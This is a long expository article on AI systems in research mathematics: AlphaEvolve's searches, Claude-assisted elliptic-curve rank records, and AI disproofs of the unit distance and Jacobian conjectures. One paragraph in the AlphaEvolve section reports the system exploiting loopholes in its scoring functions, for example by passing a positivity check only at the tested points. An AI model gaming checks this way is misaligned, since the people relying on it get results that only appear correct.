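Georgiev and his colleagues, including Wagner and the mathematician Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, improved on several, and fell short of the published results on others. They set out to report every problem they tried, even briefly, which removes part of the selection effect. But they chose the problems, and most involve finding an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible, the type of problem AlphaEvolve is designed for.

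AlphaEvolve ran in "search mode" for most of the problems. In this mode, its language model writes a program that looks for good objects, and the program has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. The program's score is that of the best object it finds. A call to the language model takes far more computation than testing one candidate, but a single call can start a search through millions of them. Early in a run, the successful programs tend to search widely, and later ones tend to make small adjustments to an object that is already good.

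One of the problems is to find a probability distribution on an interval of length ½ that makes the peak density of the sum of two independent draws as low as possible. If every number in the interval is equally likely, the peak is 2. A better distribution lowers it to π/2, about 1.5708, which was once the conjectured minimum. Any distribution with a lower peak is a counterexample to that conjecture, and people had reached 1.50992 before AlphaEvolve went lower. The cheapest way for AlphaEvolve to beat 1.50992 was to run a cheap language model many times, for a few dollars in total, even though this took about twice as many calls as with an expensive model.

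On harder problems, the quality of the model mattered more. For example, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions for a problem about Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points on a grid where arithmetic wraps around, as it does for cap sets. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible.

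A hint also made a large difference on the Nikodym problem. For certain grids with q² points, mathematicians knew how to leave out about q^1.5 of them. Without help, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out a number growing like q log q, which is far smaller when q is large. Georgiev and his colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, but not how. It immediately found sets that leave out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually matched the known result. Nobody can supply that hint on an open problem, so a system that can match a known record might have failed to discover it.

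They asked for more than individual objects in what they call generalizer mode, where one program has to work for many sizes and its score is an average over all of them. They used this for Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. On a 5 by 5 by 5 grid with wrap-around arithmetic, lines run in 31 directions, and the aim is to include them all with as few of the 125 points as possible. One of AlphaEvolve's recipes works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and uses

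p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 that is 53. The first two terms match an older construction, so the improvement is confined to the smaller terms. Deep Think, another Google system, then proved the formula, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions AlphaEvolve again found a good construction, but the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

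AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in the scoring functions, which Georgiev and his colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the scoring program tests it at only a finite number of points, a candidate can score well by dipping below zero between them. Other loopholes came from scoring steps that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the loop keeps whatever scores well. Whoever writes the scoring function therefore has to make sure that only genuine solutions get high scores.

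A scoring function can be correct and still guide the search badly. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but it doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without touching. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. AlphaEvolve generally did best when small improvements earned slightly higher scores, and sometimes struggled when they didn't.

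Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve took a few hours on average, which is little compared with a traditional computer search. The system always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and good advice in the prompt nearly always improved the result significantly. Georgiev and his colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. This supports the search hypothesis for AlphaEvolve and gives the mathematician hypothesis little support.

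### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

General-purpose language models can now work on such problems without anyone writing a scoring function. In August 2026, one entered a decades-long contest among number theorists.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Number theorists are interested in its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. One such point is (3, 5), because 27 − 2 = 25. The tangent to the curve at (3, 5) meets it again at (129/100, 383/1000), which is another rational point. On this curve, you can eventually reach every rational point from (3, 5) alone by drawing lines through known points, including tangents, and reflecting points across the x-axis. The curve therefore has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

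Dujella's *History of elliptic curves rank records* lists a curve of rank at least 3 in 1938 and one of rank at least 24 in 2000. Noam Elkies, a number theorist at Harvard, raised the record to 28 in 2006. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), experts expected a wave of new records to follow, but Elkies's stood for nearly two decades. He and Zev Klagsbrun raised it to 29 in 2024.

Elkies searched for high-rank elliptic curves among the slices of one surface. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (Elkies, 2026) gives the surface's equation, which has an extra variable t. Each value of t gives one slice, and nearly every slice is an elliptic curve. Elkies also had formulas in t for 17 independent rational points, so almost every slice has rank at least 17. He then searched for slices with additional points. High rank is slow to establish, but high-rank curves tend to have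 more solutions than average modulo small primes, so searchers can use that as a quick preliminary score. The slice at t = −9529/5471 has rank at least 28. The surface is an extreme case of a good encoding, because it provides most of the rank and the search has to find only the rest.

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* gave AI systems the open problem of finding a curve of rank at least 30. A solution consists of the curve's five coefficients and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points, which a computer can easily check. On 20 August 2026, a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Epoch AI credits both to an internal Claude model working with Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that the prompt was relatively simple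 but that Alpöge and Howell both had extensive background in the field.

Epoch AI had hoped that any AI solution would come from a useful new idea. Alpöge and Howell had not revealed the method by 25 August, the date of Elkies's paper, so nobody could tell whether it contained a new idea. Elkies checked that neither curve was a slice from his own family. Claude may have applied his technique to a different family. That would have taken more than repeating Elkies's search on a faster computer, but the idea of starting from a family that already has high rank would still have been his.

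Claude also helped reconstruct old work. Elkies had never published the equation of his surface, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in total. He expected that others could work it out from his lecture notes as a difficult exercise, but as far as he knew, nobody had until Michael Rubinstein did in August 2026, using Claude and xAI's model Grok.

The published record may exaggerate how far ahead Claude was. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) credits Elkies and Klagsbrun with a different curve of rank 30, dated 2025, and Elkies describes the Claude-assisted curve as the first *published* one. The Claude-assisted record lasted less than eight weeks. After the August announcements, Ritik Jain and Samuel Li found several more curves of rank at least 31. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li then found one of rank at least 32, and theHigherGeometer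 (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, reported on 17 October that they had the record again.

Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* gives the new curve together with 32 independent points, which prove that its rank is at least 32. Showing that the rank is exactly 32 is harder because it requires ruling out a 33rd independent point. According to Costa and Lozano-Robledo, that conclusion depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

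### The problem, the encoding, the score and the judgement

In the searches by Wagner's network, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, people supplied the problem, the encoding and the scoring function.

| Problem | Encoding | Scoring function |
|---|---|---|
| Find a graph with a lower total than the star | 171 bits, one for each possible edge | λ + μ |
| Find a large cap set in dimension 8 | A function that gives 6,561 points a priority | Number of points in the set |
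| Find small Kakeya sets | A program that builds a set for any suitable prime | Average size over many primes, adjusted for the size of the grid |
| Find a distribution whose sum has a low peak | A program that improves on the best distribution so far | Height of the peak |

People also judged which results were worth studying, whereas the search loops only optimised a score. Wagner chose to study a failed run on 30 vertices and recognised the pattern in it. AlphaEvolve's first construction for Nikodym sets in three dimensions used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think had trouble analysing them. Georgiev and his colleagues replaced them with simpler ones, added ideas from probability, and obtained a better construction, which became the basis of a separate paper by Tao.

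Much less is public about what people supplied in the Claude-assisted rank searches. Epoch AI had posed the problem, and the definition of rank provides the test of success. But the prompt was relatively simple, which suggests that Claude chose much of the approach itself.

Machines have also begun to choose encodings and training tasks. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model agent a broad mathematical objective, a budget and some suggested reading. The agent decides how to represent the objects, generates examples, trains small models on them and looks for patterns in what those models have learned. It turns the patterns into conjectures, searches for counterexamples, and tries to prove the conjectures that survive. It worked on five problems from a well-known survey of algebraic combinatorics and produced new results on four.

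The agent's choices were uneven. It trained one model whose predictions changed when two inputs were swapped, although the true value stays the same. In another investigation, it studied a shortcut that checks only some of the dimensions involved to tell when certain counting numbers are zero. It found cases that needed five, six and then seven dimensions, and kept looking for larger ones. Zeng and colleagues then directed it to look for a construction that covers every size. The resulting theorem shows that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough.

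## How did an AI model disprove the unit distance conjecture?

OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture with an infinite family of point sets that generalises the square grid Erdős used in 1946.

### Erdős's grid

Five points in the plane can have at most seven pairs that are exactly 1 apart. Nobody knows the maximum for n points when n is large, so mathematicians study how fast it grows. Placing the points 1 apart along a line gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and counting every point's neighbours counts each pair twice.

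Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some diagonals also have length 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains this with a spacing of 1/5. Two points five steps apart along a row or column are at distance 1, and so are two points separated by three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid therefore has 12 neighbours at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But longer moves are more likely to leave the grid, so on a 16 by 16 grid a spacing of 1/√65 gives only 912 pairs, compared with 976 for 1/5 and 480 for 1.

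For a large grid, the best replacement for 25 or 65 is a number that is a sum of two squares in many ways. Multiplying different primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, produces such numbers. Each extra prime doubles the number of neighbours but lengthens the moves. A grid of n points has room for about log n / log log n of these primes, which gives

n^(1 + C/log log n)

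pairs for some positive constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent sinks towards 1, though very slowly. Even for n = 10¹⁰⁰, log log n is only about 5.4.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In the usual form of the conjecture, n points have at most n^(1 + o(1)) unit distances, where o(1) tends to 0 as n grows. In a sharper form, the exponent is at most 1 + C/log log n for some constant C. To disprove the usual form, one must show that for some fixed δ > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances.

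The known upper bounds did not rule that out. Two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so two points share at most two neighbours at distance 1, which limits the number of pairs to about n^(3/2). In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the limit to O(n^(4/3)), meaning at most a constant times n^(4/3). Nobody has improved that exponent since, according to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a web page that tracks the known bounds. Most experts still believed Erdős's conjecture. Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved that for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, the maximum number of pairs is no more than about n log n.

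### More factors from the same primes

The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The absolute value of a + bi is its distance from zero. The primes that Erdős needed can be factored further in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives, for instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Both have absolute value √65, and they are two of the 16 moves on the grid with spacing 1/√65. With t primes, there are 2^t ways to choose one factor of each.

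Erdős got more choices by using more primes, whereas OpenAI's model kept a fixed list of primes and changed the number system. A number field is made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. One example is the set of numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. Its degree is 2 because it takes two fractions to specify a member. In a suitable field of degree 2f, each prime on the list splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair, so the same t primes give 2^(tf) choices.

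The next step is to turn such a field into points in the plane. Numbers of the form a + b√2, with a and b whole, crowd together on the line instead of forming a grid. For instance, 17 − 12√2 is about 0.03. But changing the sign of √2 gives 17 + 12√2, which is about 34. If each number gets both values as coordinates, the numbers spread out into a grid in two dimensions. In the same way, each member of the model's fields has f complex coordinates. Each complex number is a point in a plane, so the members that play the role of whole numbers form a grid in 2f dimensions.

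The proof in OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* first shows that the field has many members whose absolute value is 1 in every coordinate. It then takes a suitably fine grid, keeps the points within a fixed distance R of the centre in every coordinate, and drops all coordinates but the first. This leaves a finite set of points in the plane, and no two grid points land on the same spot. Adding one of the special members to a grid point moves each coordinate by exactly 1. If R is large, the new point is often still among those kept, and the two points are then exactly 1 apart in the plane.

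The special members come from the 2^(tf) choices of factors. In most number fields these factors are ideals, collections of numbers that stand in for missing factors, rather than single numbers. The ideals fall into h classes, where h is called the class number. If two ideals are in the same class, one is the other multiplied by a number α. Since the 2^(tf) choices fall into h classes, at least one class contains at least 2^(tf)/h of them. Dividing each resulting α by its complex conjugate gives a number with absolute value 1. With the Gaussian integers, for example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which is the move of three steps across and four up.

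### Why the exponent stays above 1

If h grew too fast, it would use up the extra choices. The model's proof therefore needs fields of arbitrarily large degree in which the same t primes always split completely and h stays below H^f, for some fixed H smaller than 2^t. A bound of this kind holds if the root discriminant, which measures how sparse the field's grid is for its degree, stays bounded.

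In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed a method for producing infinite towers of fields, in which each field contains the one before. The symmetries of a whole tower form a group, which mathematicians can describe by a list of generators and a list of relations that the generators satisfy. If a group of the relevant type has d generators and at most d²/4 relations, it is infinite, so the tower never ends.

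Each prime that is made to split completely in every field of the tower adds three relations. The model's answer makes about d²/100 primes split, which keeps the total number of relations well below d²/4. The number of split primes then grows like d², while the logarithm of H grows roughly like d log d if the starting field is chosen to keep H small, so 2^t exceeds H once d is large enough.

With the primes and R fixed, the number of points n is at most e^(Bf), and the points have on average at least e^(γf/2) neighbours at distance 1. The positive constants B and γ do not depend on f, so the average number of neighbours is at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed power of n. In Erdős's grid, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, so the exponent in the grid's count of unit distances tends to 1.

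### From 6 × 10⁻³⁸ to 0.014

The model proved that some δ above 0 works but did not calculate one. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof. It uses high powers of a single prime instead of many primes, as suggested by Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the paper's nine authors. Its example builds the tower from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and makes 101 split. The group has five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25. The resulting exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸.

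That number is so small partly because nobody tried to make it large. The power of 101 in the example is the lowest that satisfies the proof's inequality, and it does so only because of rounding up to a whole number. Roughly doubling the power would raise the excess over 1 to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, but any positive excess refutes the conjecture.

In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) tightened nearly every step of the original proof and reached an exponent of 1.014. The original proof used only primes that split completely, which are typically very large. Sawin allowed primes that split only partly, so he could use 2, 3 and 5. He also used a better estimate of the relevant class numbers. His tower starts from 13 primes and takes its choices from 22, which uses exactly the number of relations allowed. At this exponent, doubling n raises the guaranteed number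 of pairs per point by about 1%.

| Year | Result | Unit distances among n points |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Erdős's grid | At least n^(1 + C/log log n) |
| 1984 | Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter | At most a constant times n^(4/3) |
| 2026 | OpenAI's model | At least n^(1 + δ), with no value given for δ |
| 2026 | Alon and colleagues | Exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 2026 | Sawin | Exponent of about 1.014 |

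The three results from 2026 hold for infinitely many n, but not for every n. Sawin also proved that, without new ideas in its main steps, this way of turning fields into points cannot reach an exponent above about 1.243, so it cannot close the gap to 4/3. According to theaivaults' *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained*, he later raised the exponent to 1.0318 and lowered that limit to about 1.2143.

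### One prompt, one answer

Lijie Chen of OpenAI used the model to produce the proof, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked it. An AI wrote the prompt, which OpenAI has published. The prompt states the sharper form of the conjecture and requires a complete proof or disproof, not partial progress. It gives no hint about which answer is right or which field of mathematics might help. People examined the model's answer closely only after an AI grader had judged it very likely to be correct.

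According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Outside mathematicians confirmed the proof. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI approached because he knew the relevant number theory, wrote that he needed little time to convince himself that it was correct. Victor Wang thought the checking went smoothly because the argument was short, and that a somewhat longer one might have put people off.

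"One shot" means that nobody guided the model between the prompt and the answer, not that OpenAI ran the problem only once. After verifying the proof, OpenAI published a chart of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute, the computing effort spent on one attempt. Understanding AI interprets the chart as showing that the internal model succeeds only half the time with the most compute. That is a high rate for a problem that had been open for 80 years, and it makes it very unlikely that the proof was a one-in-a-thousand fluke. But OpenAI measured the rate on a problem it already knew the model could solve, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model would solve the other Erdős problems in the collection.

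The proof paper prints the model's final answer word for word, but OpenAI released the reasoning behind it only as a summary, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, which may leave out or tidy up some of the model's attempts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI did not release the model's original output, which is true only of the reasoning.

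In the summary, the model first works out how many unit-distance pairs Erdős's grid gives and looks for a loophole in the problem's wording. It tries combining separate copies of a good arrangement, but the result is worse. It then tries projecting the corners of a high-dimensional cube onto the plane, which gives only about n log n pairs. It also tries powers of (3 + 4i)/5, which lead back to the Gaussian integers. Finally, it goes through the known methods for proving upper bounds and finds none that gives a bound close to the conjectured one.

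The model then writes that the best arrangements can always be given coordinates that solve polynomial equations, though perhaps of enormous degree. It suggests that the degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples" and adds, "Number fields deserve a closer look." A few lines later, it writes that the other coordinates could cancel any gain, and it reaches the decisive idea only after that.

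### Nine reactions

The nine mathematicians added personal reflections to their paper at OpenAI's request. All of them accept the proof, and several praise it highly. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and Litt calls it the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting in itself. The nine disagree about how original the proof is.

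Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit, saying it had "original ingenious ideas" and carried them through to the end. Alon stresses that it succeeded where many excellent researchers had tried and failed. Melanie Matchett Wood finds the argument beautiful but believes the nine of them could have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. She adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group or ask it to look for a counterexample.

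Jacob Tsimerman's experience is some evidence that looking for a counterexample wasn't the only hard part. He had briefly tried to build one from number fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow but found this "a very scary dynamic" with too many choices to get right, and he made no progress. One person's short attempt is too little to refute Wood's claim about nine people, but it does count against the stronger suggestion, in the essay on Schneier on Security, that a number theorist who set out to refute the conjecture would probably have succeeded. Tsimerman announced in July 2026, two months after his reflection appeared, that he was joining OpenAI.

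Sawin explains why the route was easy to miss. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger pieces of it. This gives Erdős's bound again for every field, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a field of higher degree to help. The bound improves only when the size of the piece stays fixed and the degree grows.

Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. For this proof, his list begins with looking for a counterexample and generalising the best known construction. Sawin suggested a further hint to use fields of growing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short, and guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed a much longer one, though he admits to "speculating wildly". Understanding AI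 reports that soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. This fits Gowers's view, although anyone who writes a hint after reading the solution already knows which hint will work.

Most of the ingredients already existed. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite towers to construct error-correcting codes in the 1980s. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about ideals sharing a class. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. Letting the degree grow was new for this problem, although Wang points out that it had been decisive elsewhere. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but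 "highly non-trivial" generalisation of Erdős's. He thinks a human would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that number fields could help and know the theory of towers, and that few people met all four conditions.

Wood and Wang also raise the question of credit. The model's answer names classical theorems but cites no papers, and OpenAI's staff added the references later. If a person left out such closely related work, Wood writes, mathematicians would assume the person didn't know it, but they cannot assume that about a model trained on the literature.

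It mattered a great deal to Gowers and Bloom that the result was a disproof. Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and felt relieved the next morning. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim that this is what happened. Bloom was also less surprised once he heard that it was a counterexample. He thinks a proof would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, which this construction does not provide. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts OpenAI consulted agreed that a proof would have been much richer. Alon doesn't value the result less for being a disproof, and he considers the surprising answer part of the achievement.

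The decision to attempt a disproof is harder to assess. The prompt was neutral and most experts believed the conjecture, so the decision could show good judgement, which would support the mathematician hypothesis. Shankar noticed that most of the model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, and suggests that this reflects a mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and "a predisposition to attempt constructions". But a model that tries to build a counterexample to every conjecture would also have made the right choice here. We would have to see how the model handles true conjectures to tell whether it used judgement or followed a habit.

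### What followed

Mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of a second conjecture, the sum-product conjecture. It concerns how many different sums and products you can get by adding or multiplying the numbers in a set in pairs, where a number can be paired with itself. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 sums but 42 products, while 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 give 55 sums but only 19 products. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that no large set keeps both counts low, and that for n numbers the larger count should grow almost as fast as n². According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, four mathematicians, including Bloom, found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than this. For whole numbers, the conjecture was still open when the article appeared in August 2026.

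Bloom had already thought a good deal about the sum-product problem. He told New Scientist, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that people are willing to try harder when they know something might be possible. AlphaEvolve had benefited from the same kind of information when its users told it how small a Nikodym set could be.

*Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives a different construction from number fields. It refutes only the sharper form of Erdős's conjecture, because its exponent still approaches 1. Its moves of length 1 come from units. A unit is a whole-number member of a field whose reciprocal is also a whole-number member. OpenAI's model considered such units early in its reasoning but dropped them because the fields it was examining contain only finitely many. The paper uses another type of field, which contains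 infinitely many.

The method does not transfer easily to every related problem. Erdős also asked how few different distances n points can determine, and Guth and Katz had already proved that his grid is close to the best possible. In his reflection, Sawin considers using number fields to close the remaining gap. For unit distances, each extra factor of a prime doubles the number of choices, but for distinct distances, a factor of size p improves the count only by a multiple of about 1 + 1/p. That is too little to offset the loss from making the primes meet the required conditions. He finds a similar obstacle for unit distances in three dimensions.

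## How did an AI model disprove the Jacobian conjecture?

Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture with three polynomials in three variables. They take up 216 characters, and anyone who knows some calculus can check them, but how the model found them is much less clear.

### Reversible nearby and reversible everywhere

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, calculating each entry with a polynomial. One example sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Its inverse sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) and is also a polynomial map.

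The Jacobian matrix of a map lists how fast each output changes with each input. In this example, its rows are (1, 0) and (2x, 1), so its determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 2x = 1 at every point. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point.

The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Ludwig Kraus proposed a version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its current form in 1939. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant, so Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, restates the conjecture as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

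The claim is false for maps in general. The map that sends (x, y) to (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ) has determinant 1 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0) and (2πi, 0) to (1, 0). The conjecture was that polynomial maps cannot do this.

### Three points with one image

Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. The calculation is short on the plane x = 0, where the rates of change are:

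| | With x | With y | With z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Q | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A 3 by 3 determinant adds and subtracts products that take one entry from each row and each column. Here the only product without a zero is 2 × 1 × 1, along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, which is subtracted. The determinant is therefore −2 for all y and z. Away from this plane, the expansion is longer but routine, and every term except −2 cancels.

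Three different points have the same image:

| (x, y, z) | 1 + xy | 4 + 3xy | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, −16) | 1 | 4 | −16 + 16 = 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −1, 5) | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 |
| (−1, 2, 8) | −1 | −2 | −8 + 8 = 0 | 2 − 24 + 24 = 2 | −2 − 6 + 8 = 0 |

An inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to all three points, so the map has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise.

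### The two-variable case is still open

The map also refutes the conjecture for every number of variables above three. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains that adding variables and leaving them unchanged is enough to show this. The conjecture is true in one variable, because a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant is linear.

*Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (November 2026) lists the two-variable conjecture as still open. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (November 2026) reports that mathematicians have become fixated on this case and that neither humans nor AI have found a proof or a counterexample. Any two-variable counterexample would have to be quite different from Alpöge's. His map has degree 7, because the exponents in its highest-degree term, x³y³z, add up to 7. Tzuong-Tsieng Moh's computer-assisted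 work from 1983 rules out every two-variable counterexample of degree 100 or less. Alpöge's map also typically sends three points to the same point, and S. Yu. Orevkov proved in the 1980s that no two-variable counterexample does that.

### What Alpöge and Anthropic have disclosed

Alpöge's post thanked his friend Akhil (Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago) for asking about the conjecture and his friend "fable" for working during the World Cup final. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Mathew with suggesting the problem. It isn't public whether Mathew suggested looking for a counterexample or simply raised the question.

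A footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says that a prompt with encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The encouragement was similar to that used in an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, the post's main subject, in which a staff member who is not a mathematician mostly sent Claude messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". This is the only official detail about the Jacobian prompt. Such encouragement contains no mathematics, but the rest of the prompt may have. Naskręcki's remark that it was more than a one-line prompt suggests this, although he too was waiting for Alpöge's write-up.

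Alpöge promised a full account, but by November 2026 neither he nor Anthropic had published the prompts, the model's reasoning, the number of failed attempts or the computing time. They also had not said whether Claude ran code or a computer algebra system, or how much Alpöge guided it.

Other people have tried to reconstruct how Claude found the counterexample. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the forum user SonOfLilit had one copy of Claude Fable read the answer and write directions that did not give it away. A second copy then tried to follow them, and SonOfLilit added hints when it struggled and removed details when it found the task too easy. At least one run succeeded. This shows that the counterexample can be reached this way, but the directions were written from the answer, so Claude may have originally found it differently.

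According to The Next Web, the OpenAI researcher Aaron Lou said that an internal version of Codex had found essentially the same counterexample on its own. If so, the result did not depend on Alpöge's particular prompts. Codex's finding would be less impressive if the model already had information that the conjecture was false.

The training data may also have helped. Adrian Vasiu suggested that AI models had been trained on a January 2025 draft about the Jacobian problem that he had written with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber. Alpöge wrote in September that the three mathematicians and their method deserve credit too, to the extent that their line of work plausibly leads to the counterexample.

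### What a blind search would have cost

A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has up to 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has up to 360. The map's Jacobian determinant can have degree 18, and for it to be constant, all 1,329 coefficients other than the constant term must be zero. Tao compared these 1,329 conditions with the 120 coefficients of one polynomial and concluded that brute force was very unlikely to have found such a map. The conditions still far outnumber the 360 coefficients that *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) gives for the whole map.

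Blumberg's remark that machines can check all the polynomials is wrong if he meant it literally. Alpöge's map, when multiplied out, has 16 terms and whole-number coefficients between −3 and 12. There are about 10⁵⁰³ maps of degree 7 or less whose coefficients are whole numbers from −12 to 12. Limiting the search to those with 16 terms would still leave about 3 × 10⁴⁹, and a computer that tested a trillion every second would need about 10³⁰ years to check them.

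A search needs far less computation if it starts with the right restriction. Alpöge's map has a symmetry: if you multiply x by a number k and divide y by k and z by k², then P is divided by k², Q is divided by k and R is multiplied by k. Only 26 of the 360 coefficients are compatible with this symmetry, and at most 36 of the 1,329 conditions remain. A computer algebra system might solve a system of equations that size directly, without trying values one by one.

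So fast search could have produced the map, but only after someone or something had narrowed the problem. Choosing how to narrow it would have been the mathematical part of the work. If Claude made that choice, the result supports the mathematician hypothesis as well as the search hypothesis, but if Alpöge did, it is mostly evidence of good search. The unpublished prompts and reasoning would show who made it.

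### Three ways to factor a cubic

Mathew told Roytburg that AI gives the "how" without the "why", and that it would be nice to be able to tell a story. Within a day of the announcement, Andy Jiang had already posted a geometric explanation, which he also found using AI, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026). Tao then worked out a more elementary version on his blog, What's new.

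His version starts from the multiplication of a linear expression by a quadratic one:

(as + bt)(cs² + dst + et²)

The result is a cubic in s and t. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors. Any one of them can be the linear expression, with the other two multiplied to form the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic.

Alpöge's map is this multiplication in disguise. The input (x, y, z) stands for a pair whose linear factor is xs + (1 + xy)t, and the output stands for the cubic

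(R/2)s³ + s²t + (Q/2)st² + Pt³

For the output (0, 2, 0), the cubic is s²t + st², which equals st(s + t). The three points in the earlier table correspond to its three linear factors:

| (x, y, z) | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, −16) | t | s² + st |
| (1, −1, 5) | s | st + t² |
| (−1, 2, 8) | −s − t | −st |

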